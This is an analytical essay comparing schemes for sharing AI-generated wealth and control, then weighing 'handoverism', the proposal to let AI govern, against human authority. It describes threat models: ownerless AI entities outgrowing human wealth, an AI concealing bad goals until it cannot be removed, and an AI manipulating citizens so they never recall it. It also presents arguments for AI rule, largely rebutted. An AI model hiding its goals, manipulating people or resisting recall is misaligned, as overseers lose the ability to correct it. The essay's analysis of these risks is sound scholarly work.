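A resident could own part of the machines that took over the work. If AI systems and robots generated nearly all of the world's income, their owners could live without wages. But ownership would give them a say in what the machines did only if it came with votes or some other means of control. For example, a resident could receive £5,000 a year from the company that runs the water network and still have no influence over where its crews dig.

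### Income and control

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho of Epoch AI compare proposals for sharing AI's wealth by how much control over capital each gives people. Capital here means everything productive except labour, from pumps to data centres. A basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives people very little control because they can influence firms only by electing politicians who tax and regulate those firms. With a public fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote at company meetings and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares and can cast the votes herself.

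Owning shares individually may give people no more control than owning them through a public fund. Suppose the city's 10,000 households own 40 per cent of the water board's AI supplier. If each holds 0.004 per cent, few will read the accounts, and the managers can ignore any one household. A fund with the whole 40 per cent could replace the directors if shareholders with just over another 10 per cent voted with it. But whoever ran the fund would decide how it voted.

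People could use a basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that the state should hand out shares instead of cash. In favor of shares, Trammell and Ho suggest that many people would save too little or invest badly on their own, and that the state might manage capital more cheaply than millions of small investors. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few rich owners who could use their machines to gain political power.

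After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. As Yelizarova recounts in *The Missing Institution*, most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few oligarchs ended up with much of the wealth. She thinks Czechoslovakia did better because its government explained the scheme to citizens and its economy was more stable. But many people there handed their vouchers to investment funds, and some fund managers stripped the companies of their assets. A ban on selling vouchers would have helped the Russians, but it wouldn't have prevented this asset stripping.

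### The case for owning the machines

Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ownership will matter far more once machines can do all the work. Until now, machines have needed people to operate them. A water authority with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh excavator, so as owners buy more machines, each machine earns less and drivers become more valuable. This has helped keep capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 per cent. If excavators drive themselves, the eleventh is nearly as useful as the first, and capital's share could approach 100 per cent.

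Most people own very little of the capital that would benefit. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the public shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1 per cent. About half of what the poorest half own is real estate, typically their own homes, which don't help produce robots or computers. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen because rich people save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies closed to small investors.

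They therefore recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, and especially on large inheritances. But owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose two countries start with equal capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their new money into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital as its neighbour after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, and within a year if it earns 100 per cent. Countries would therefore have to agree on the tax, but with returns that high, a tax haven could grow powerful enough to ignore them.

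In the reply *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) found it hard to keep track of the argument's many parts, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The forecast is most convincing as a conditional claim. If labour stops limiting production, owners will receive nearly all the income, and whether most people are owners will depend on policy.

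### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes spreading ownership before AGI arrives. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Foreign rivals could then share in the profits and decisions, which might make them less desperate to win a race. Bostrom prefers this to inventing a new institution because courts and investors already know how to protect shareholders. He calls the model "basically the status quo", or at least an ideal that the status quo partly matches, and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

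Giving some shares more votes than others could separate income from control. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares pay the same profit, but class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. If 90 per cent of the shares were class A, 9 per cent class B and 1 per cent class C, the class A owners would get 90 per cent of the profit but less than 8 per cent of the votes, while the class C owners would have 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed, but he also suggests that founders and other key parties could hold the class C shares.

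He argues that his model would still be fairer to the world than an American government project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans controlled a project equally and nobody else had any control, the coefficient would be 0.96.

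Bostrom's model lets more people take part than a democratically controlled American project would, but it may take fewer of them to settle a decision. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a majority of them would be about 2.1 per cent. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and share ownership is probably more concentrated. With one vote per share, roughly 1 per cent of the world's people could therefore hold a majority of the votes. Bostrom is right, though, that an American project might not stay under democratic control.

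The model is also designed to make it hard for governments to seize the company, for example by putting data centres in several countries. This would protect small foreign shareholders, but also the initial distribution of votes, even if it is a bad one. Governments could still regulate the company or stop it from building more advanced systems. Bostrom intends the arrangement mainly for the period before superintelligence, and hopes people will know better by then what should replace it.

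### Why owners may lose control

Beren Millidge (2024), an AI researcher, challenges the whole approach in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He mainly compares humans to Europe's landed aristocrats, who held most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, often without any violent revolution, because the new wealth came from factories and railways and went largely to the people who built them.

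People today could buy a little of every company, much as aristocrats could have sold their land and bought shares in industry. Millidge argues that nobody can fully do this, because much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders can't invest in or don't know about. A firm that grows from its own profits may need little outside investment. If the original owners keep 99 per cent of the wealth in each round of growth, they still have 61 per cent after 50 rounds. If they keep only half each round, which he thinks is closer to the historical record, they have 3 per cent after five rounds.

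Owners also depend on managers. Shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies have little reason to study any one of them, and managers know far more about the business than shareholders do. AI managers that think faster than people and can easily coordinate with one another would widen this gap. Millidge therefore expects that humans' loss of power could become irreversible while they still owned nearly everything.

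A share is a legal claim, so it has value only if courts uphold it and someone enforces their orders. If AI systems keep the share register, decide disputes and enforce the rulings, shareholders can collect dividends only as long as those systems, or whoever instructs them, continue to recognise the claim. Owning the AI systems doesn't solve this problem, because that ownership is also a legal claim and depends on the same enforcement.

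The two sides disagree most sharply about who will own the new firms. Millidge expects AI systems to build up wealth of their own, much as the industrialists did. Trammell and Patel assume that AI entrepreneurs will be property, so their earnings will go to their owners, and new founders will no longer displace the old rich. Both could be right if some legal systems let AI systems own property and others don't.

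### A worked example

Suppose people own 90 per cent of the world's wealth, and AI-run entities without human owners hold the other 10 per cent. Both earn 20 per cent a year. People consume a quarter of their return, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent, while the entities reinvest everything and grow by 20 per cent. The human share after *t* years is

*S* = 0.9 × 1.15ᵗ / (0.9 × 1.15ᵗ + 0.1 × 1.2ᵗ)

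This comes to about 52 per cent after 50 years and 11 per cent after 100. But human wealth would grow more than a thousandfold in the first 50 years, so people might not feel that anything was wrong. These rates are illustrative, and no economy has ever sustained anything like them, but changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years |
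|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 11% |
| People consume only 5% of their return | 86% | 80% |
| Both earn 5% a year | 83% | 73% |
| The entities start with 1% of wealth | 92% | 58% |
| People reinvest everything, but the entities earn 25% | 54% | 13% |
| Both earn 20% and reinvest everything | 90% | 90% |

The result comes from the five-point gap in growth. A smaller starting share for the entities only delays it. If everyone earned and saved at the same rate, shares would never change. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar future, in which equally good AI advisers give all investors the same return. But equal returns wouldn't keep shares constant if some owners had to spend money on food and housing and others didn't.

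Governments could close the gap by taxing away a quarter of the entities' return. If people spent that money, both sides would grow by 15 per cent a year and people would keep their 90 per cent share. A spending rule could do the same. American foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, which is a quarter of the return for an entity that earns 20 per cent. But if returns rose to 100 per cent and people still consumed a quarter of theirs, the 5 per cent rule would hardly slow the entities' growth, and the human share would fall to about 4 per cent after 50 years.

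### Banning entities without owners

Millidge wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves economically. He thinks companies have little reason to build them, since a system that follows its owner's wishes is more useful to the owner. Even so, he expects some to appear eventually, through mistakes, malice or gradually increasing autonomy.

A ban on ownerless entities would keep the human share in the example at 100 per cent, but most people's share could still shrink. If a few heirs took the entities' place, also starting with 10 per cent and reinvesting everything, they would hold 48 per cent after 50 years and 89 per cent after 100. A ban therefore needs a tax or spending rule as well to prevent rule by a few people.

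The law would also have to consider who controls wealth, as well as who legally owns it. A trust could have a human beneficiary who receives a small allowance but can't instruct the AI that runs it. Its wealth would formally count as human-owned. A better test would be whether some person could make the trust sell its assets or change what it does. Even that might not be enough if the person could only choose among options the AI offered.

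Some people object to such a ban on moral grounds. A reply to Millidge's essay on LessWrong argues that if AI systems deserve a share of the future, as human children do, a peaceful decline in the human share is much less troubling. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* similarly describes people and AI systems sharing power to their mutual benefit. Whether or not AI systems deserve a share, the example gives reason to doubt that people would keep their influence.

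### What a worldwide basic income would cost

A basic income for everyone on Earth would be very expensive today. UBC's *Basic income could solve global poverty and stop environmental destruction, study finds* (2024) puts the cost at $41.6 trillion a year, about 30 per cent of world output, or $7.1 trillion if only people below the poverty line received it. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that payments equal to each country's poverty line would cost 29.9 per cent of output in high-income countries and 79.1 per cent in low-income ones, according to a summary by BIEN, a network of basic income advocates. The average of 39.4 per cent overstates the share of world output needed, because poor countries produce only a tiny part of that output.

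In *Global basic income as the ultimate human safety net*, the campaign group Equal Right proposes a smaller payment of $30 to $100 a month for every adult and child. For about 8.2 billion people, that would total $3 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Equal Right would raise the money from sources such as carbon charges and taxes on wealth and financial transactions.

A large enough public fund could pay for a basic income without new taxes. If it spent 5 per cent of its assets each year, it would need assets worth six years of world output to pay out 30 per cent of world output annually. Norway's fund, one of the largest in the world relative to the size of its country's economy, holds assets worth about four years of Norway's output.

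Growth would make the payments more affordable. If output grew tenfold and the payments kept their present value, their cost would fall from 30 per cent of output to 3 per cent. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave away 1 per cent of their wealth, that wealth would have to double 16 times for the gift to reach $500,000 for each person on Earth. That would take 80 years if their wealth doubled every five years, or eight years if it doubled every six months. The essay argues that the main danger of very capable AI isn't a lack of material comfort. This fits the distinction between income and control, because a billionaire's gift could make everyone comfortable and still leave every decision with the billionaire.

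Economic models of these policies can overlook decision-making power. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) derive a condition under which all national income goes to capital owners, and find that tax-funded basic income is the better remedy. That may be true for income, but the owners would still control the capital.

### Whether a dividend gives people a say

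Alaska's Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. As Yelizarova points out, Alaskans don't own the fund, and the state can reduce the payments. During a budget crisis in 2016, the governor cut that year's payment by about half, and the state supreme court upheld the cut the next year.

The Alaska Permanent Fund's dividend seems to make residents defend the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of Alaskan voters opposed using some of its earnings to balance the state budget. The legislature nevertheless began using earnings for the budget in 2018. Residents' votes probably delayed the change, but receiving the dividend gave them no power to stop it.

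Trammell and Ho note that Norway's oil fund pays for public services. Unlike Alaska's fund, it pays citizens no dividend. Norwegians have a say in the fund through parliament, which sets its rules and in 2015 told it to sell its holdings in companies that depended heavily on coal. Because the fund owns around 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, Norwegian voters have a little influence over thousands of foreign companies.

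The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians gives its members a stronger right to their payments. Yelizarova reports that members receive $3,000 to $6,000 from casino revenue twice a year, that tribal law protects the payments, and that the community governs the fund. A similar law could stop a minister from cutting off strikers' basic income, at least as long as the courts stayed independent.

In all these places, citizens vote and most adults can still work, so the funds don't test whether payments would survive without human labour. Trammell and Ho think they might, as pensions do now. They compare the arrangement to tax collection, in which each rich person pays partly because the others would support punishing her if she didn't. But a shock could break down this mutual enforcement, and people who only received the payments could do little to restore it.

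### Computing power and off switches

Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of an advanced AI model's computing power, to use, sell or give away. Unlike cash, this would directly give people the ability to get work done. If 2,000 residents each had an hour of AI work a week, they could pool it to check the water board's cost estimates or draw up their own eastern programme. They would still need access to the pipe data, and a company that hosted the computing could cut off their shares. If people could sell their shares permanently, many might, for the same reasons the Russians sold their vouchers.

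Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen some equipment with a "kill switch", which would let her direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could use the switches instead of striking. If the 3,000 eastern households each controlled one ten-thousandth of the water network's machinery, they could together stop 30 per cent of it. Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch as an extreme illustration and warn that it could be immensely dangerous. A hacker might stop every pump, and the strikers would run out of water too.

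Trammell and Patel similarly argue that people can have power because production needs them or because they can cause destruction, and they think institutions could be designed to preserve enough of this power to give people a say. One reader of their essay replied that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, rulers would see a large, free population as a danger and have a reason to reduce it. This is a strong objection to relying on violence, but it applies less to a legal right to switch off equipment that the state depends on.

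### The five tests

These ratings assume that each scheme covers everyone in a country and starts while elections still work.

| Test | Basic income | Public fund | Personal shares | Computing allotment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives competition | Weak | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| Resists capture | Weak | Weak | Fair | Weak |
| Lets people judge | Little effect | Fair | Weak | Strong |
| Allows correction | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair |
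| Includes most people | Strong | Strong | Depends on resale | Strong |

Basic income is vulnerable to competition because owners can move their capital to avoid the taxes that fund it. A public fund is less vulnerable because it can own shares in companies that move, but a government that captures the fund controls both its money and the votes attached to its shares. Shares held by individuals are harder to capture all at once, though few people would know enough to vote well. A computing allotment could help by giving shareholders their own AI analysts, provided the analysts didn't all come from the company they were meant to check.

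A national scheme also leaves out everyone in other countries. Yelizarova proposes a global dividend that would begin with the poorest communities, perhaps funded by equity in AI companies or taxes on their profits. She acknowledges that companies can shift or hide profits, and that public bodies might have to acquire equity before anyone knows which companies will matter. If they waited, it would be easier to choose companies, but the shares would cost more and the people who needed them would have less bargaining power.

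## Letting trusted AI systems govern, and the case for human authority

Dividends, AI representatives and limits on computing power are all meant to keep people in charge. Some people in the AI industry expect such efforts to fail, and some think people would be better off if AI governed them. By November 2026, the second view was known as "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide humanity's future.

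Some who expect this are resigned rather than enthusiastic. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who told her that permanent rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome. But he couldn't see where else humanity would go after superintelligence, and he thought AI rule much better than everyone dying. According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is probably a rough impression, since Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay.

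### The case for giving up authority

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that supporters of a handover use self-driving cars as an example. They argue that once AI has a better safety record than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If AI drivers killed a tenth as many, letting only people drive would mean more than a million additional deaths a year.

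The same reasoning could apply to government. Suppose a country's health ministers save 50,000 lives a year with their budget, and a wiser AI could save 80,000 with the same money. Keeping the ministers in charge would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, and the families of the dead might reasonably ask why preserving anyone's right to decide justified those deaths.

A good AI might also be fairer. Politicians have little electoral reason to care about foreigners, children or people not yet born, since none of them can vote. An AI that gave everyone's interests equal weight wouldn't neglect these groups to win an election, and it wouldn't take bribes or practise nepotism.

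The realistic alternative to AI rule may also be worse than today's democracies. Wisdom of Crowds' *Humanity Matters* describes an essay in which Tom Davidson argues that AI is likely to centralise power, and that people should then prefer an AI ruler to a human one. His reason is that evolution made people selfish, while current AI systems tend to be kind, cooperative and open-minded. This is a good argument against a human dictator, but it doesn't show that AI would govern better than a working democracy. Current systems also behave well under companies that can retrain them, but their good behaviour now is weak evidence of how they would behave if nobody could retrain them.

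An AI can carry out a task while people still choose the goal, as when a driverless car goes where its passenger asks. Dario Amodei, whose earlier remarks critics read as support for a handover, relies on a similar distinction. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes handing government to AI but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Supporters of a handover can reply that people also die from badly chosen goals. For example, if voters choose low water bills over new mains and residents fall ill, better engineering won't correct the choice.

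### What AI government might look like

In the simplest version, one benevolent AI makes the laws, sets the budgets and directs the ministries. Michael Parekh, in *AI*, lists five versions: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". "Kemalist" presumably refers to Turkey's army, which several times removed elected governments in the name of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded. Such an AI would leave politics to people until it judged they had gone too far, much like the AI in Plan A that refuses to help a president carry out a coup.

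Several AI systems could instead govern together and check one another. If three systems decide by majority, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having bad goals, the chance that a majority has bad goals is about 0.7 per cent. A flaw that all three picked up in training would remove most of that protection. The systems might also make deals with one another that harm people. Any two of the three could settle a decision, and no person would have a vote.

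An AI could also enforce only basic rights and leave people otherwise free. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a human version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which people form many different communities and may leave any of them. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) considers how such a world might develop after AGI. The outcome depends on whether communities can preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas can move between them.

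| | Open borders | Closed borders |
|---|---|---|
| Communities keep their cultures | Many ways of life, and people can change between them | Each community is stuck with its own values |
| Communities lose their cultures | One culture takes over everywhere | Cultures decay and no outside influence revives them |

Ramsahoye prefers borders open enough for people to move and for moral ideas to spread, but protected enough to stop a hostile culture from taking over. Someone would have to set that balance, and an AI meant to enforce only basic rights might end up doing so. Enforcing even a short list of rights could lead it to govern a great deal. Suppose a community teaches its children nothing about the outside world, so that they have the right to leave but can't imagine using it. If the AI requires better schools, it is making education policy, but if it doesn't, the right to leave may be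 worth very little.

### Correcting a system nobody can verify

The case for a handover assumes that the AI is wise and good. People would have to be confident of this before giving up the power to remove it. Good conduct alone can't justify that confidence, because a system that planned to behave well only until it was safe from removal would have the same record.

Suppose people are 90 per cent sure that an AI is good, and a bad one would have a 5 per cent chance each year of revealing itself. After 20 years with no sign that the AI is bad, they should be about 96 per cent sure it is good. But if a bad AI could hide its goals perfectly, they should remain only 90 per cent sure, however long they watched.

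Whether they should keep the power to recall the AI depends on what that power costs. Say a permanent AI government is worth 100 if the AI is good and nothing if it isn't. With a power of recall, a good AI is worth 99, because people occasionally interrupt it by mistake, and a bad one is worth 50, because they eventually remove it. If *g* is the chance that the AI is good, keeping the power is better when

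99*g* + 50(1 − *g*) > 100*g*

or *g* < 0.98. If people interfered so often that a good AI was worth only 90, they should keep the power only if *g* were below 0.83. This argument therefore favours a recall that people use rarely and competently. It would also lose its force if researchers found a way to prove that an AI's goals were good.

### Consent of the governed

Consent matters even if everyone knows the AI is good. A woman whose neighbour is better with money may ask him for advice, but his skill doesn't entitle him to take over her bank account. He needs her permission, and she can withdraw it.

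In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei notes that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but writes that even if it were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and that the same applies to rule by AI.

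*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that nobody voted for AI companies to build AGI, and that a legitimate process would start with whether to build it at all. Its example is a project in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but Anthropic decided which question to ask and what to do with the answers. This objection applies to much more than AI government, but it is particularly serious there because the company that trained the ruler would have influenced every later law.

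A single vote might not be enough to justify permanent AI rule either. People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they might win the next one. If 60 per cent of a country voted for permanent AI rule, the other 40 per cent would never get another chance to win, and within a century nearly everyone living under the arrangement would have been born too late to vote on it. These objections apply to imposing AI rule or making it permanent, but a people could still consent to AI government for a fixed term, as they consent to a president.

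### Deciding as part of a good life

People also value making their own choices, including bad ones. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids treating an adult as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. She still gets to decide whom to marry and how to spend her savings, even if her family is certain, and correct, that she is choosing badly.

John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about whole peoples in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a perfectly good, all-seeing despot, and argued that people with no part in their common affairs would stop thinking about them and become passive and narrow. If Mill was right, an AI that cared about people would have a reason not to govern them too thoroughly.

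Most people take little part in government now, which complicates the case for human authority. A voter in a country of 50 million has almost no chance of changing an election result, so she might lose very little by giving up her vote. An AI that enforced only basic rights might even give her more choices in her own life, for example by freeing her from a bad employer. Members of a small water board or a parish council would lose much more, because their choices often change the result.

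It is also hard to say how many lives this value is worth. A country might accept slightly worse roads so that residents could plan them. It would be much harder to justify 30,000 avoidable deaths a year by arguing that ministers and voters grow by making decisions. This suggests that people should hand more of the work to AI where they agree on the goal and lives depend on skill, but keep choosing which goals to pursue. Amodei seems to hold a similar view, since Mills reports him saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse.

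### Rule by the knowledgeable

For more than two thousand years, philosophers have argued about whether the wisest should rule. In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm and ignore the one person who can navigate. His philosopher-rulers train until age fifty, and the city's guardians own no private property, so they have less reason to serve themselves.

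Plato was less trusting in the *Laws*, where he tells a myth about the god Kronos. Kronos knows that no human being can hold absolute power without becoming arrogant and unjust, so he appoints spirits to govern people, as people govern sheep. Plato concluded that cities without such spirits should be ruled by law. Supporters of AI government could answer that engineers may soon be able to build AI systems that can govern as the spirits did.

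Mill wanted every adult to have a voice, with some exceptions. He would have given educated people extra votes, but only if they could not outvote everyone else and poor people could earn the extra votes too. In *On Liberty*, he also accepted despotism over peoples he considered uncivilised, as long as it aimed to improve them, and he spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A superintelligence might think that people today were no more ready to govern themselves, and could use Mill's argument to justify ruling them.

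Jason Brennan makes the modern case for rule by the knowledgeable in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that citizens have a right not to be subject to incompetent high-stakes political decisions, much as a defendant can object to being convicted by an ignorant or careless jury. One of his proposals is to record voters' preferences, knowledge and backgrounds, then estimate what they would have wanted if better informed. An AI could probably make such estimates well, but whoever chose the knowledge test could influence the results.

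David Estlund had already replied in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He adds that educated voters may share unnoticed biases that could cancel out the benefit of their knowledge.

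The comparison with human experts fails in several places. An AI's advantage might be much larger than any professor's and easier to demonstrate, at least on factual questions, which makes Estlund's point about disputed expertise less convincing there. But no exam can settle how much freedom is worth compared with safety. Human experts also live under the laws they make and need bakers and soldiers, who can refuse to work for them, whereas an AI might not need anyone. Mill's labourer could study to earn extra votes, but no amount of study would qualify a person to join a government of superintelligences. Estlund's question about what makes someone boss still applies to an AI, because it doesn't depend on how much the expert knows.

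### The "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the AI industry has largely stopped asking this question. In an October 2026 lecture, he described a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force in society, and said that many who share this view don't think the change is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball despises this consensus and rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy".

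Ball bases human standing on history rather than intelligence, since he expects AI to surpass people. He argues that people built civilisation, discovered morality and law, and handed all of it down, so it belongs to them even if AI comes to take part in it. This argument doesn't require people to be cleverer than AI, but European aristocrats defended their privileges in much the same way, by pointing to what their ancestors had done. A newborn baby also has rights without having built anything. Ball's more convincing argument is that people have lives that can go well or badly, and that a citizen doesn't lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement.

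In *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a critic in The Harvard Salient objects that being human isn't a reason in itself. The critic wants a defence of human authority based on what is valuable in people, especially their freedom and their capacity for virtue. But that defence could make a person's right to vote depend on their virtue, which is close to the rule by the best that Ball wants to avoid.

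Ball's alternative is less developed than his objection. He observes that people who held the consensus view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment and loss of influence than it has. He hopes people will use AI to ask bolder questions, becoming "a man expanded". But he admits that if autonomous companies start to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. The Harvard Salient, which is hostile to him, says his remedies included tighter limits on AI systems, restricted access to information about AI, and perhaps nationalising the industry. Those measures could keep people in charge of decisions, but might concentrate that power in a small group.

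Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He argues that every alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence, is unstable or worse, and that most AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI to monitor other AI and keep trustworthy systems ahead of dangerous ones. Barak thinks the current path won't achieve this, and his plan would require limiting the speed of progress, which he doesn't know how to do.

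### Unequal relations and AI successors

Richard Ngo accepts that great inequality is coming and asks how to make it healthy. He suggested parents and children as a model for living with far more powerful beings. Good parents want their children to manage without them, so an AI government that followed this model would teach people the skills they needed to remove it. When parents are cruel, teachers can report them and courts can take the children away. With AI in charge, the only court strong enough to intervene might be another AI, and people would then depend on that one too.

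Others accept that people may stop mattering much. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Elon Musk predicting that AI will be in charge in the long run, and Sam Altman writing in 2017 that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence unless the two merged. But in November 2026, Altman said that losing all "agency and control and voice" in return for a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

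The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that we should think of advanced AI systems as our descendants. Human values have changed so much over the centuries that our ancestors might find us alien too, and few of us think they should have stopped us from existing. Matthew Barnett, who has argued for giving AI systems legal rights, doubts that keeping AI loyal to people would make the future much better morally, because people mostly want things for themselves and their families.

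These arguments depend partly on whether AI systems have experiences that matter. If a trillion of them each counted for one hundredth of a person, their interests would outweigh those of all 8 billion people. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* observes that some ethical principles seem to require giving humanity a radically lower priority, and that readers can either accept this conclusion or take it as a reason to reject the principles. Either way, having interests that count doesn't by itself give AI systems a right to rule. People can owe animals decent treatment without owing them a say in government, and by the same reasoning, AI systems could owe people decent treatment without owing them a say in government.

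### Two peoples who hand over power

Respekt's *Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly* describes a red button that Americans could press to make China the world's first hyperpower. In return they would get new medicines, cheap energy and long lives of luxury, but they could never take back control. The trade resembles permanently handing control to AI.

A people might press such a button after a free and well-informed vote in which 90 per cent choose permanent rule by a good AI. Most voters would get what they wanted, but they would have used their authority for the last time and couldn't reverse the decision if they changed their minds ten years later. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person can't use her freedom to sell herself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justified letting her choose. A permanent handover has the same problem,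 even if life under the AI is pleasant. It also takes away the authority of the 10 per cent who voted against it and of everyone born later, none of whom agreed to give it up.

A people might have the power to recall their AI government at any election but never want to use it. By the definition of effective authority, they have lost no authority so far, because the outcome would change if they wanted something else. Whether this is true in practice depends on why they never want a recall. If they follow the government's work, understand it and like the results, they are in much the same position as a town that keeps re-electing a good mayor, though they may miss out on the experience of governing.

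People are much worse off if the AI governing them has made sure they never object. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, imagines an AI that gets people to serve it by convincing them that the arrangement was their idea and that the AI is serving them. These people could still vote the AI out, but it has already influenced how they will vote.

A power can also fade because nobody uses it. British monarchs can formally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and a king who tried it now would probably lose the power or the throne. If people never recalled their AI government, doing so might seem just as unthinkable after a century. They could guard against this by making AI rule end every ten years unless voters renewed it, and by having people run a few ministries without AI between votes.

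### The five tests

These ratings assume that the AI systems are competent, start out with good aims and cannot be recalled.

| Test | One benevolent AI | Council of AIs | AI that enforces basic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives competition | Strong | Fair | Strong |
| Resists capture | Weak | Fair | Weak |
| Lets people judge | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Allows correction | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Includes most people | Weak | Weak | Fair |

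AI government deals best with competition, because a dominant AI could stop ruthless rivals from growing too strong. It is most vulnerable to capture before it takes power, when a few people at one company could give it a hidden loyalty. Members of a council of AI systems might expose one another's mistakes, which would help people judge them, but people couldn't act on what they learned. An AI that enforced only basic rights would let people correct mistakes within their own communities, though they couldn't change its list of rights.

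An AI government that treats everyone equally might get the residents with brown water their new mains sooner than any human board would. Its ratings for inclusion are still low because neither they nor anyone else in the city would have a say in its decisions. A working power of recall would improve the ratings for correction and inclusion, as long as voters had information that didn't come from the AI and enough people still knew how to run the water network.
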